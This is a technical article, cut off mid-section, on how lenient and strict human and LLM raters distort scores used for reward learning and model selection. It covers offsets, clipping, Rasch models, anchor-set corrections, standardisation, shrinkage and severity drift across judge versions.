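# Effects of rater leniency and strictness on reward learning and model selection

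## Lenient and strict raters, and how their scores reach a model

AI developers use scores to train their models and to compare them. A person, or often another language model, reads a model's answer and gives it a score, such as 7 out of 10. Two raters can agree completely about which answers are better and still give different scores because one is more lenient. Psychologists have studied this difference among examiners and supervisors for about a century. AI development differs in that the scores are then used to train another model or to decide which of several models a company releases. The effect of a strict or lenient rater depends a good deal on how the scores are used.

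A rater is a person or language model that scores outputs. A large language model (LLM) prompted to score or compare outputs is called an LLM judge. Severity is how far a rater's scores fall below a reference for the same outputs, so a lenient rater has negative severity. The outputs must be the same because a low average may only mean that the rater saw poor work. Jin and Eckes (2022) similarly describe severity as a drop in the average score that the quality of the performances does not explain.

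Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980), in *Rating the Ratings*, traced the vocabulary of leniency and severity to the 1920s and early 1930s, when Kingsbury wrote of high and low raters, Kneeland apparently coined "lenient", and Ford added "severe". They also showed that later researchers used the terms for different things. Some meant scores above or below what the performance deserved. Others compared a rater's average with the midpoint of the scale, which makes sense only if average performance belongs at the midpoint, and employers who select and train staff well try to raise it above that.

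Eckes (2017), in *Rater effects*, allows the reference to be either a group of other raters or benchmark ratings, which are scores that experts have usually agreed on beforehand. If the group is generous, an ordinary rater will look strict. Statistical models can estimate severity when raters have scored some of the same items. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies one such model to both people and LLM judges. In that model, a higher value means a stricter rater, as it does here.

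### Three uses of a score

*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) lists several uses of human ratings in AI development: fine-tuning data, preference data for reinforcement learning, training data for LLM judges, and quality labels for finished outputs. To study leniency, it helps to group these uses by what happens to a rating after the rater records it.

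One use of raters' scores is to fit a reward model, which learns from ratings or comparisons to predict a score for a new output. Training a language model can involve far more outputs than people could read, so the reward model scores outputs in their place. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual kind, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The training data may be rankings, which put answers in order, or ratings, which give each answer a score. Developers commonly train on rankings, but they can turn ratings into the same form by pairing the highest-rated answer to a prompt with a lower-rated one. The reward model then learns to give the preferred answer a higher score.

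That conversion discards how much better the preferred answer was. Meta kept some of this information in Llama 2 by adding a margin to the training objective. If the raters gave one answer 5 and another 2, the margin could be 3, and the reward model had to score the two answers further apart than it would for a near tie. Meta dropped the margin in Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains. A developer can also fit a reward model to the ratings themselves, so that its output approximates the number a rater would have given.

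The scores can also serve to update a policy. The policy is the model in training, seen as a rule that gives each possible output or action a probability. In the loop that Lambert describes, the policy generates answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. A policy can also learn without a reward model. In *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017) set up a translation system that produces one translation of a sentence, receives one rating for it, and learns directly from that rating. The rater is then the reward function, so any peculiarity in how the rater uses the scale directly affects training. An LLM judge can also be the rater.

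Finally, developers use scores to choose between existing models, without training on those scores. A developer may have two finished models, or several saved versions from one training run. Raters, also called evaluators in this role, score each one's answers, and the developer compares the averages. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish reanalysed data of this type. Fifteen trained raters scored summaries of news articles on 7-point scales for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources, including human writers.

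### Three answers on a ten-point scale

Suppose a language model produces three answers, A, B and C, whose reference scores are 8, 6 and 4 on a scale from 1 to 10. A strict rater gives them 6, 4 and 2, while a lenient rater gives them 10, 8 and 6.

Both raters put A first and C last. Both leave a gap of two points between A and B and another two between B and C, exactly as in the reference. Only the level has moved. The reference average is 6, the strict rater's is 4 and the lenient rater's is 8, so the strict rater has a severity of 2 and the lenient rater a severity of −2. (Under the midpoint definition that Saal and colleagues criticised, the reference itself would come out as slightly lenient, since the midpoint of this scale is 5.5.)

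The strict and lenient scores have a correlation of exactly 1, although the two raters are four points apart on every answer, so a developer who ran the usual correlation check would miss the difference. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) makes this point about the statistics people commonly use to select LLM judges. Correlations and rank comparisons cannot measure severity because they do not depend on the level of the scores.

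### Four ways to keep the order and change the numbers

These two raters differ in the simplest way. Wang and Shah (2018) give a more general description in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*. Each output has a true value, and each rater has a private function that turns true values into scores. The only requirement is that this function always rises, so each rater gives better outputs higher scores. Two raters with different functions will therefore rank all outputs in the same order, though their scores may have little else in common.

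Let q be the reference score of an output. A rater with offset b adds b to every score, and so reports q + b. The strict rater has b = −2, and the lenient rater has b = +2. An offset does not change the differences between scores from the same rater.

A stretch multiplies all score differences by the same positive number, and a number below 1 pulls the scores together. A rater who spreads answers out might report 6 + 1.5 × (q − 6), which turns 8, 6 and 4 into 9, 6 and 3. Each gap grows from two points to three. The average is still 6, so the rater has a severity of zero but scores two of the three answers differently from the reference. Stretch and offset can occur together. Wang and Shah mention corrections that assume this combination and estimate two numbers for each rater, but they doubt that people's habits are usually so simple.

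A curved scale preserves the order of the answers but changes the relative size of the gaps between them. Nguyen and colleagues used such a curve to imitate harsh and generous raters, placing true quality between 0 and 1 and raising it to a power. A power above 1 makes the rater harsh, especially towards middling work, and a power below 1 makes the rater generous. Dividing the example's scores by ten gives 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. A harsh rater who squares them gets 0.64, 0.36 and 0.16, or 6.4, 3.6 and 1.6 on the original scale. The gap between A and B is now 2.8 points and the gap between B and C is 2.0, although the two gaps were equal in the reference scores. This rater's average severity is about 2.1, close to that of the strict rater with the plain offset. The two would look much alike in a table of severities, even though only the rater with the plain offset preserves the spacing of the answers.

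Clipping happens because scales end, so a rater who would like to give 12 out of 10 has to write 10. If a very lenient rater adds four points to everything, A should get 12, B 10 and C 8, but the recorded scores are 10, 10 and 8. A and B are now tied, and nobody who sees only the scores can tell which was better. If the rater adds three points instead, the scores are 10, 9 and 7, and A's lead over B shrinks from two points to one. A strict rater's scores can be clipped in the same way at the bottom of the scale. Wang and Shah's description doesn't cover clipping, since their functions never go flat. Lenient and strict raters never reverse a pair, but clipping can make them tie one, which is why they rank outputs only *almost* identically.

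| Rater | A | B | C | Gap A to B | Gap B to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Offset (subtracts 2) | 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Stretch (multiplies distances from 6 by 1.5) | 9 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Curved scale (squares the score as a fraction of 10) | 6.4 | 3.6 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Clipping (adds 4, stops at 10) | 10 | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |

In the running example, the lenient rater scores answer A two points above its reference score of 8, which gives it a 10. A better answer, with a reference score of 9, would also get a 10 because the scale stops there. A constant offset can therefore turn into clipping when the outputs improve.

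Coarse scales also create ties. A rater limited to whole numbers, or to one to five stars, has to give the same score to answers that differ slightly in quality. This can happen anywhere on the scale, even if the rater isn't harsh. Nguyen and colleagues therefore simulate rounding separately from harshness.

### Noise, halo and central tendency

Raters make other kinds of errors, some of which are easy to confuse with severity. Random noise is the part of a score that would change if the same rater scored the same answer again. A noisy rater might give A an 8 today and a 7 next week, and might sometimes rank B above A. Averaging many independent scores reduces this noise but does not remove an offset, because the strict rater who gives A a 6 will give it a 6 again, and the average will still be 6.

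Halo occurs when a rater's overall impression of an answer influences all of its sub-scores, such as those for accuracy and clarity. If an answer deserves 9 for accuracy and 7 for clarity, a rater influenced by halo might give it 8 for both. The average is still 8, so halo need not involve any severity, but the sub-scores no longer show that the answer is weaker on clarity. Saal and colleagues found that researchers agreed much better about the meaning of halo than about that of leniency, though they still measured halo in several ways.

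Central tendency is the habit of avoiding the ends of the scale. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, who call it centrality, give the example of a rater who uses only 3, 4 and 5 on a scale from 1 to 7. On the ten-point scale, such a rater might give A, B and C the scores 7, 6 and 5. A stretch with a multiplier of one half could produce the same scores, so the two ideas overlap, but a stretch describes what happens to the gaps between scores, wherever the scores lie, while central tendency describes scores that cluster around the middle. Saal and colleagues recommend a separate term, restriction of range, for scores that cluster at any point. A rater who gives everything 8 or 9 restricts the range and is probably lenient, but shows no central tendency.

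A rater's severity can also depend on whose work they are rating. Eckes describes raters who are harsh with some groups of examinees and mild with others. The counterpart in AI evaluation is a rater-by-model interaction, where a rater is more lenient or more severe towards a particular model than towards others. A single offset can't describe such a rater, because their severity changes with the model that wrote the answer.

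### Order, differences, averages and pass marks

The effect of a rater's leniency or strictness depends on how the next step uses the scores. If that step uses only their order, as when ratings are converted into preferred and rejected answers, the strict and lenient raters are interchangeable, provided that the same rater scores both answers in a pair. If different raters score them, the order can be wrong. Suppose the strict rater gives A a 6 and the lenient rater gives B an 8. B is then preferred, although A is the better answer. If the lenient rater had scored C instead, C would have tied with A at 6, although the reference puts them four points apart. Wang and Shah start from this situation, with two items and two reviewers who each score one item.

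A step that uses score differences depends on the size of the gaps between scores as well as their order. The margin between A and C would be four points under the reference, the strict rater, and the lenient rater, because a constant offset within one rater's scores cancels in subtraction. A stretch does not cancel, so the rater in the table who stretches the scale would produce a margin of six. A curved scale enlarges some margins relative to others. In a policy update, the offset is removed only if the algorithm compares each score with some typical score instead of using the raw score.

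A rater's leniency or strictness shifts the average of their scores. Suppose two models each give three answers, with reference scores of 8, 6 and 4. If the strict rater scores one model and the lenient rater scores the other, the models' averages are 4 and 8, and a developer would see a large advantage where none exists. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish warn about this. If one rater scores both models, both averages shift by the same amount and the comparison is still fair, as long as the rater treats the two models alike and no score reaches the end of the scale.

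Leniency and strictness affect a fixed pass mark most, because the mark stays the same when a rater's scores shift up or down. Suppose the mark is 6. A and B pass by the reference scores, but the strict rater passes only A, and the lenient rater passes all three. Sunkavalli counts pass marks among the absolute uses of scores, where agreement about ranking gives no protection against these differences. A developer who keeps only answers that score 6 or more as training data would keep one answer or three, depending on the rater.

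## Measuring a rater's severity and correcting for it

When all raters score the same outputs, comparing their average scores is enough to measure severity. In large rating projects, people usually have time for only part of the data, so each rater sees a different selection, and a low average may come from a strict rater or from poor answers. Examination boards have the same problem when examiners mark different candidates. A common solution is a statistical model that estimates the quality of the work and the severity of the raters together.

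### The many-facet Rasch model

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish apply one such model, the many-facet Rasch model, to human ratings of AI outputs. Linacre introduced it in 1989 by extending Georg Rasch's earlier model of test answers. A facet is anything that can raise or lower a score, such as the output, the dimension on which the rater scores it, or the rater. The model consists of one equation:

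log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − ρ − τₖ

Pₖ is the probability that a rater gives an output the score k, and Pₖ₋₁ is the probability of the score one step lower. Their ratio is the odds of the higher score against the lower one. The equation uses the natural logarithm of these odds, measured in logits. At zero logits the two scores are equally likely, and at positive values the higher score is more likely.

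On the right-hand side, θ is the quality of the output, and larger values of the other three terms make a high score less likely. The term δ is the difficulty of the item, meaning a rating dimension such as accuracy or coherence. Accuracy has a high δ if raters seldom give it high marks, even for good answers. The term ρ is the severity of the rater. The threshold τₖ is specific to the step from score k − 1 to score k, because some steps on a scale are harder to reach than others.

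Suppose an answer has a quality of 2 logits, and the item's difficulty, the rater's severity and the threshold between "good" and "excellent" are each 0.5 logits. Subtracting all three from the quality leaves 0.5 logits. The odds are then about 1.65 to 1, so a rater choosing between these two scores picks "excellent" about 62% of the time. If the rater is one logit more severe and nothing else changes, the result is −0.5 logits and the share falls to 38%.

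The number of points by which a given severity in logits changes a score depends on the quality of the answer. On a scale with only "fail" and "pass", one extra logit of severity lowers the chance of a pass from 50% to 27% for a borderline answer, but only from 95% to 88% for a very good one. Severity matters most in the middle of the scale and least near its ends, where scores have less room to move. This suits rating scales better than adding or subtracting a fixed number of points, which would eventually push scores past the end.

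The thresholds can also describe how a rater uses the scale. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish give each rater a separate set of thresholds and treat a wide spread among them as a sign of central tendency, since the rater is then less likely to give the highest and lowest scores. Two raters can therefore have the same severity but different thresholds.

Only differences between the terms affect the probabilities. If every output were one logit better and every rater one logit stricter, the equation would predict the same scores, so the analyst has to choose a zero point. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* fits the model once to human raters and once to LLM raters. Each fit has its own zero point, so a human and an LLM judge with the same estimated severity need not be equally strict. To compare them, an analyst has to anchor both groups to the same outputs or to a common reference.

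The standard model also makes strong assumptions. It treats all raters as equally consistent and gives each rater one severity for all the work they see, as Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026) point out in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*. Their version lets a rater be harsher towards some subjects than others and lets raters differ in how sharply they separate good work from bad, but it needs more data to estimate.

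### Why raters must share some outputs

Suppose one rater scores ten answers and averages 4, while another scores ten different answers and averages 8. The first ten answers may be worse, or the first rater may be harsher. Any mix of the two would fit the averages equally well, and adding more answers scored by only one rater would not help. If both raters also score the same additional answer, and the first gives it a 4 and the second an 8, that is evidence that the raters differ by about four points and that the two sets of answers are about equally good. A single shared answer gives a noisy estimate, so a real project needs several.

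*Subset reconnection*, a help page for the Rasch-model software Winsteps, describes a case in which two judges rate the creativity of Anne, Betty and Chris, and two other judges rate David, Edward, Fred and George. Betty's ten ratings average 6.3, the highest of the seven people, and George is second with 5.3. Betty may be the most creative, or her judges may be more lenient. The software warns the user that the data contain two disconnected subsets. The user can then assume either that the two pairs of judges are equally severe on average or that the two groups of people are equally creative on average. Nothing in the ratings favours either assumption. In plain averages, the first leaves Betty one point ahead of George, while the second attributes the difference between the groups to the judges and cuts her lead to a little under 0.6.

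Random assignment makes such assumptions more reasonable, but Linacre (2013), in *Disconnected Subsets, Guttman Patterns and Data Connectivity*, still calls them arbitrary because some people will gain and others lose by them. He also describes how disconnection can happen by accident, for example when raters are supposed to change partners every session but keep the same ones. He therefore advises analysing the data from the first ratings onwards, while there is still time to collect the missing links.

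Not every rater has to score every output. If the first rater scores some of the same outputs as the second, and the second scores others in common with a third, the analyst can compare the first with the third through the second. Winsteps' *Judging Plans and Experimental Designs* contrasts a complete set of 1,152 essay ratings with a reduced plan of 180 that still connects all the examinees, judges and items. The smaller plan requires less than a sixth of the rating work but gives less precise estimates. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest three to five ratings for each output, but warn that repeated ratings alone do not link raters. If two groups of five raters have no outputs in common, comparing the groups is as ambiguous as comparing two single raters with none in common.

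Even well-connected data can fail to give a usable estimate of a rater's severity if the rater's scores hardly vary. Linacre notes that a perfect test score corresponds to an infinite ability in the Rasch model. The same arithmetic applies to a rater who gives every output the top score, because those ratings show that the rater is lenient but put no upper limit on the leniency.

Raters can also be connected through an anchor set, a group of outputs with trusted reference scores. Each rater scores the anchors alongside their other work, which links the raters to one another and shows how severe or lenient each is relative to the reference. Missing overlap is mainly a problem with human raters, because an LLM judge can score an anchor set in minutes and can often score the whole dataset.

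### LLM raters on a human scale

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used anchoring to compare LLMs with people. Their data contained 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated for hate speech on ten items, from disrespect to calls for genocide. They fitted a Rasch model to the human ratings and fixed the comments' scores and the items' difficulties at the human values. They then asked nine LLMs to rate 70 comments, each of which already had more than 200 human annotations, and estimated each LLM's severity on the human scale.

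All nine were less severe than the median human rater. Here a high score means that a comment is hateful, so a less severe rater is more likely to label comments hateful. Someone whose comments a platform removes might well call such a rater strict. The sign of a severity estimate depends on what a high score means, and a developer has to check this before calling a judge lenient.

In a larger group of 33 LLMs, models that scored higher on a general capability index tended to be more severe, with a correlation of .52. Capability predicted severity only roughly, since models from the same provider could differ widely.

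Sachdeva and Boudol also found that one severity per LLM was too simple. They added a term for each combination of LLM and item, and 30 of the 90 terms differed significantly from zero. The LLMs were more lenient on the general hate speech item than their overall severity predicted, and mostly more severe on the items about dehumanisation, violence and genocide. Severity also changed with the group that a comment targeted. Reversing the order of the questions in the prompt made most of the LLMs more severe, significantly so for four of the nine. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of choosing the higher of two neighbouring scores fell by almost half. A severity estimate for an LLM judge therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model.

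### Twelve LLM judges and 2,377 essays

Sunkavalli measured severity in a setting that hardly needed the Rasch model, because the LLM judges scored every essay. The audit, from August 2026, used 12 judges from four providers. They scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, the Brazilian school-leaving examination, on a scale from 0 to 1,000, and 1,400 English essays from four sets in the public ASAP collection. Each judge scored each essay three times, except that Claude Sonnet 4 became unavailable before the English essays, which left 11 judges for those. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and the main analyses before collecting the data. The audit's 110,571 calls cost about $460.

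On ENEM, the most lenient of the 12 judges, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 30 points above the human reference, while the most severe, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 points below it. This 219-point gap is more than a fifth of the scale. Even so, all 12 judges' scores correlated with the human scores at between .47 and .56.

The human reference for ENEM is imperfect because it comes from websites that correct practice essays, and the data do not identify who gave the scores. If the reference scores were too high or too low overall, every judge's severity would change by the same amount and the range would still be 219. The claim that 11 of the 12 judges were stricter than people therefore depends on the reference much more than the range does.

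Two trained raters had independently scored each of the English essays, so the LLM judges can be compared with trained people. The two raters' averages differed by 0.7 to 1.0% of the score range, depending on the set of essays, while the harshest and most lenient of the 11 LLM judges differed by 15 to 33%. The gap is partly due to the number of judges, because the extremes of 11 judges will normally lie further apart than two raters do. Sunkavalli therefore also compared standard deviations, which do not grow with the number of raters in this way, and the judges' severities still varied 8 to 15 times as much as those of the trained raters.

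A judge's severity did not carry over from one task to another. Llama 3.3 70B, the one lenient judge on ENEM, scored the English essays an average of 19% of the score range below the human raters. Asking for a single overall score on ENEM instead of five separate scores also changed the judges' severities, in some cases by more than three quarters of a standard deviation of the human scores. Rewording the instructions left the order of the judges mostly unchanged in Portuguese but changed it considerably in English. Randomness in the judges' answers had little effect by comparison. When Sunkavalli set the sampling temperature to zero, which makes a model's output nearly repeatable, no judge's average score changed by more than 9 points out of 1,000.

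Severity also seemed to vary with essay quality. On ENEM, the judges averaged 62 points above the human score for the weakest fifth of essays and 216 points below it for the strongest fifth. Part of this pattern would appear even if severity were constant. Human scores contain error, so some of the highest-scored essays were scored too high by chance, and a second rating of those would tend to be lower. Sunkavalli removed this effect on the English essays by sorting them with one human rater's scores and comparing the judges' scores with the other's. On two of the four sets, the judges were still relatively lenient with weak essays and relatively severe with strong ones. The third set showed no such pattern, and the fourth, made up of long narratives, showed the reverse.

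Sunkavalli also looked for halo, and regards the question of whether the judges show more of it than people as open. The planned comparison suggested that the judges had at least as much halo as trained people, but the two groups scored different essays with different rubrics. On the same English essays, no judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two human raters. In a smaller test, asking for each sub-score in a separate call roughly halved the judges' halo.

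Developers often rank candidate judges by their agreement with people, which Sunkavalli measured with quadratically weighted kappa. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and the weighting makes large disagreements count more than small ones. Unlike a correlation, kappa can fall when a judge scores everything too low, so correcting for severity might change which judge ranks first. To test this, Sunkavalli estimated each judge's offsets on a random half of the essays, removed them from the scores on the other half, and ranked the judges on that second half with and without the correction.

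The correction reversed 16 pairs of judges, but the largest reversal was only .029 in kappa. Sunkavalli shuffled the corrections at random and found that a reversal among the 66 pairs would have to reach .107 to be convincing. The audit therefore did not show that correcting severity reorders judges ranked by agreement with people. Smaller effects remain possible, because the audit could detect only reversals above about .11, a large difference given that the judges' kappas on the full set ran from .18 to .38. The result applies to choosing a judge and gives no evidence about choosing between models whose answers a judge has scored, where the scores play a different role.

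### Correcting scores with an anchor set

The simplest correction uses one number for each rater. The rater scores the anchor set, and the analyst subtracts the rater's average from the reference average and adds the difference to all the rater's later scores. For the strict rater in the running example, the difference is 2, and adding it turns 6, 4 and 2 back into 8, 6 and 4.

Linear equating corrects a rater's offset and stretch by estimating two numbers, a shift and a scale factor, that make the rater's scores match the reference in average and spread. If the rater's anchor scores have mean m and standard deviation s, and the reference scores have mean M and standard deviation S, a new score x becomes M + (S / s) × (x − m).

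Equipercentile mapping matches scores by rank. A score above 70% of the rater's anchor scores becomes the reference score above 70% of the reference scores. The mapping can follow a curved relationship between the rater's scores and the reference scores, but the analyst has to estimate the whole curve from the anchors.

The table shows the three corrections applied to the raters from the earlier example, using the three answers as the anchor set. The reference scores are 8, 6 and 4.

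| Rater and original scores for A, B, C | Mean offset | Linear equating | Equipercentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset: 6, 4, 2 | 8, 6, 4 | 8, 6, 4 | 8, 6, 4 |
| Stretch: 9, 6, 3 | 9, 6, 3 | 8, 6, 4 | 8, 6, 4 |
| Curved scale: 6.4, 3.6, 1.6 | 8.5, 5.7, 3.7 | 8.1, 5.8, 4.1 | 8, 6, 4 |
| Clipping: 10, 10, 8 | 6.7, 6.7, 4.7 | 7.2, 7.2, 3.7 | 7, 7, 4 |

When clipping gives A and B the same score, none of the corrections separates them. In the other rows, the more flexible methods do better, but these raters make no random errors and the corrections are not tested on new answers. With real raters, a flexible method can also fit random errors in the anchor scores.

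This drawback appeared when Sunkavalli tested the corrections on new essays. The test used root mean squared error (RMSE), a typical distance between a judge's score and the human reference that gives extra weight to large misses. Without correction, the judges' average RMSE on ENEM was 191 points. With 100 anchor essays, it fell to 160 after a mean offset, 154 after linear equating and 178 after equipercentile mapping. The difference between the first two methods was too small to show that linear equating is better. Equipercentile mapping did worse than either because it overfitted the anchors. The mean offset gave most of its benefit with a small anchor set, reaching 167 with 10 essays and 162 with 30.

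An error of more than 150 points remained because the judges' scores also differ from the human reference on individual essays, which shifting the whole scale can't correct. Some of the remaining error is in the reference itself. A judge's squared RMSE is the square of its average error plus the variance of its errors around that average, and an offset correction can remove only the first part. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most severe of the 12 judges, had an RMSE of 243 and an average error of 189, so a perfect offset correction would leave about 153, taking it from the largest error to the smallest. Llama 3.3 70B, the only lenient judge, had an RMSE of 183 and an average error of only 30, so the same correction would leave about 180, the largest of the corrected errors. Sunkavalli did not test whether this order could be due to chance, and most of the corrected errors are close together. Still,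 a judge's raw error can be a poor guide to how useful the judge will be after calibration.

Sunkavalli also tested how a correction affects pass/fail decisions. With the pass mark at 600 on ENEM, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all the essays, judged against the human reference. Applying a mean offset from 100 anchors reduced this share to 10%, but the judge then also wrongly passed 16%. About a quarter of the essays were still misclassified, and Sunkavalli concluded that none of the judges was fit to make such decisions alone.

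### Standardising each rater

An analyst without reference scores can instead convert each rater's scores to z-scores by subtracting that rater's average and dividing by that rater's standard deviation. If several raters have scored the same outputs, this removes differences in both offset and stretch. For example, a strict rater's 6, 4 and 2 and a lenient rater's 10, 8 and 6 both become 1, 0 and −1.

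Standardising each rater's scores fails when raters have seen material of different quality. Suppose two raters have identical standards. One gives three answers from a strong model 9, 8 and 7, and the other gives three answers from a weaker model 6, 5 and 4. Both sets become 1, 0 and −1 after standardisation, so both models average zero and the strong model's real three-point lead disappears. If one rater had scored all six answers, the models would have averaged about 0.8 and −0.8, preserving the lead.

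This is the problem of missing overlap again. The scores 9, 8, 7 and 6, 5, 4 could also have come from a lenient and a strict rater who saw equally good answers, in which case standardisation would have been right. Standardisation implicitly assumes that every rater received answers with the same average quality and spread.

*On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT* (Knowles, 2021) examines a competition that relied on this assumption. WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, ranks translation systems by z-scores of human ratings on a scale from 0 to 100. Knowles shows that a translation's z-score can change with the other translations in its batch. In a batch with raw scores of 25, 50, 50 and 75, a raw score of 50 becomes a z-score of 0. It becomes 0.39 if the batch is 0, 25, 50 and 75, and −0.39 if the batch is 25, 50, 75 and 100. A system can therefore score higher when its translations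 are batched with poor ones and lower when they are batched with good ones.

WMT's standard batches in 2018 contained the same proportion of translations from every system, which kept this effect small. From 2019, raters in some evaluations scored whole documents drawn at random from all the systems together, and a batch no longer had to cover every system. In simulations with real WMT data, Knowles found that very good or very bad systems could affect the ranking of the rest. If standardisation corrected only for the raters, removing one system from the data would not change the order of the others.

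When raters score a shared set of outputs, an analyst can compare their severity without guessing how much the material affected their scores. In 2022, WMT had several annotators score the same calibration set, and Knowles and Lo (2024), in *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, found that the annotators used the scale from 0 to 100 very differently even on identical translations. An analyst can use each rater's average and standard deviation on such a set to standardize the rest of that rater's scores. Scores that were high because the rater received good material then stay high.

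### Shrinking uncertain estimates

Severity is hard to estimate for a rater with few ratings. If a rater's first five scores are 20 points above what others would give, the rater may be lenient, or the difference may be due to chance. Subtracting the full 20 points from the rater's scores may add more error than it removes.

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applies an old statistical remedy to this problem. The name stands for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage. The method starts from an existing reward model and fits a straight line for each rater, which converts the reward model's score r into the score that the rater would give: α × r + β. The slope α is the rater's stretch and β is the rater's offset, so a high β means a lenient rater. PEBS then pulls each rater's slope and offset towards the average of all raters. The rater's own estimate gets the weight

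ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

and the average gets the rest. Here τ² is the variance of the true values across raters (it has nothing to do with the thresholds in the Rasch model), and V is the uncertainty of this rater's estimate, which shrinks as ratings accumulate.

Raj tested the method on PRISM, a dataset in which people from 75 countries rated answers from language models between 0 and 100. With Raj's estimates for PRISM, a rater's own offset has a weight of about 0.51 after five ratings and about 0.91 after 50. A rater who appears 20 points too lenient would thus get a correction of about 10 points after five ratings and 18 after 50.

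On ratings that Raj had held back, a single line for all 1,394 raters predicted scores with an RMSE of 25.52. Fitting a separate line for each rater reduced the RMSE to 23.73, and shrinkage reduced it further to 23.33, which is 8.58% below the single line's RMSE. Most of this gain came from the offsets, since shrinking only those gave a 7.46% reduction. The full method's gain was 5.88% when Raj held out whole conversations. Shrinkage improved predictions for about 72% of raters and worsened them for the rest. With around three ratings per person, it did worse than the single line, so Raj advises using the single line until a rater has given at least five ratings.

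The 8.58% measures how well the method predicts ratings, not whether a model trained on the corrected scores behaves better. A rater's line with a positive slope never changes the order of two answers, and the reward model ordered the same share of answer pairs correctly, .6834, with and without shrinkage. Raj also reports a separate, brief policy-training trial in which the corrected reward held up better than the uncorrected one as training went on.

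PEBS needs no overlap between raters, because every rater's line uses the same reward model as a reference. But if one person's conversations contained better answers than the reward model recognised, that person will look lenient. Coarse scales are also a problem. On a dataset with five-point preferences, Raj's formula predicted a gain of about 18%, but the actual gain was below half a per cent.

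### When severity changes over time

All these corrections assume that a rater will be as strict tomorrow as on the day of the calibration. Human raters often are not. Hung and Wang (2012), summarised in *Leniency of Raters across Time-Points*, followed five managers who assessed 238 workers on four occasions. The managers' severity changed without a predictable pattern, although one of them was the strictest every time. (The managers rated different departments, so this comparison assumes that the departments had equally good workers.)

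A Rasch model can estimate a rater's severity separately for each period, but each estimate then uses fewer ratings. *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* (Uto, 2022) links severity in each period to severity in the one before, since a rater who was strict last week is likely to be fairly strict this week. Mignemi and colleagues add a different kind of change, in which the quality of one piece of work affects the score of the next. For example, an average answer may look worse straight after an excellent one.

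With an LLM judge, the main risk is a sudden change in severity when the provider replaces the model. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer judges, and severity changed in all five. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the ENEM essays 45 points higher than Sonnet 4, and Sonnet 4.6 then scored them 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5. Nova 2 Lite was 125 points more lenient than its predecessor. In the other two pairs, the newer judge was more severe, by 71 points from Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 and by 19 points from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6. All the judges ran on one hosted platform, so the audit can't separate changes in the models from changes in the serving software.

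Agreement with people, measured by kappa, clearly changed in four of the five pairs. This refuted Sunkavalli's expectation that severity would shift while agreement stayed the same. A developer who monitored agreement would therefore have noticed most of the updates, but would not have learned whether the new judge was stricter or more lenient, or by how much.

A developer can answer both questions by re-scoring a fixed anchor set. In Sunkavalli's simulations, scoring 20 essays with both the old and the new version was enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the fifth, a shift of 19 points, took about 100 essays. A developer who switched from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 without recalibrating would have seen scores for the same essays drop by 133 points. Calibrating each version separately on 100 anchor essays removed the drop on average, and the remaining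 error was at most about 13 points in 95% of the simulated cases.

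## What a rater's offset does to a learned reward

Developers often train reward models on ratings without correcting for each rater's severity. If one rater scored every answer, the offset only raises or lowers all rewards together. If different raters scored different answers, the learned reward can be higher for some answers only because more lenient raters scored them. Training on comparisons avoids much of this problem if the same rater judged both answers in each pair, but it discards information that scores contain.

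### Scores from one rater

A common way to fit a reward model to scores is least squares, which makes the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual scores as small as possible. Write the prediction as a + g(x), where x is a prompt with its answer, g(x) is the part of the prediction that depends on them, and a is the intercept, a constant in every prediction. For a rater with offset b, the error on an answer with reference score q is

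(q + b) − (a + g(x)) = q − ((a − b) + g(x))

The right-hand side is the error that the same g would make on the reference scores with an intercept of a − b. So for every fit to the rater's scores, there is a fit to the reference scores with the same g and the same error. The best g is therefore the same for both sets of scores, and only the intercept differs, by b.

Suppose answers A, B and C contain four, three and two relevant facts, and their quality depends on that number. The reference scores of 8, 6 and 4 fit the line 2 × facts. The strict rater's scores fit 2 × facts − 2, and the lenient rater's fit 2 × facts + 2. On all three lines, each additional fact adds two points. Stretching the reference scores to 9, 6 and 3 would change the slope, giving the line 3 × facts − 3.

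This argument requires a model that can shift all its predictions by the same amount. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, describe the typical reward model as a language model with a final set of weights that turns its internal representation of the text into one number. It has no intercept, which would add such a shift directly. A large network can produce a nearly constant shift in other ways, so the result should still hold approximately. Short training or a penalty on large weights could keep the model from learning the full offset.

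### Several raters who scored different answers

With enough data, a flexible model fitted by least squares predicts the average score for each kind of answer. When the scores come from several raters, that average has two parts:

predicted reward = average quality of such answers + average offset of the raters who scored them

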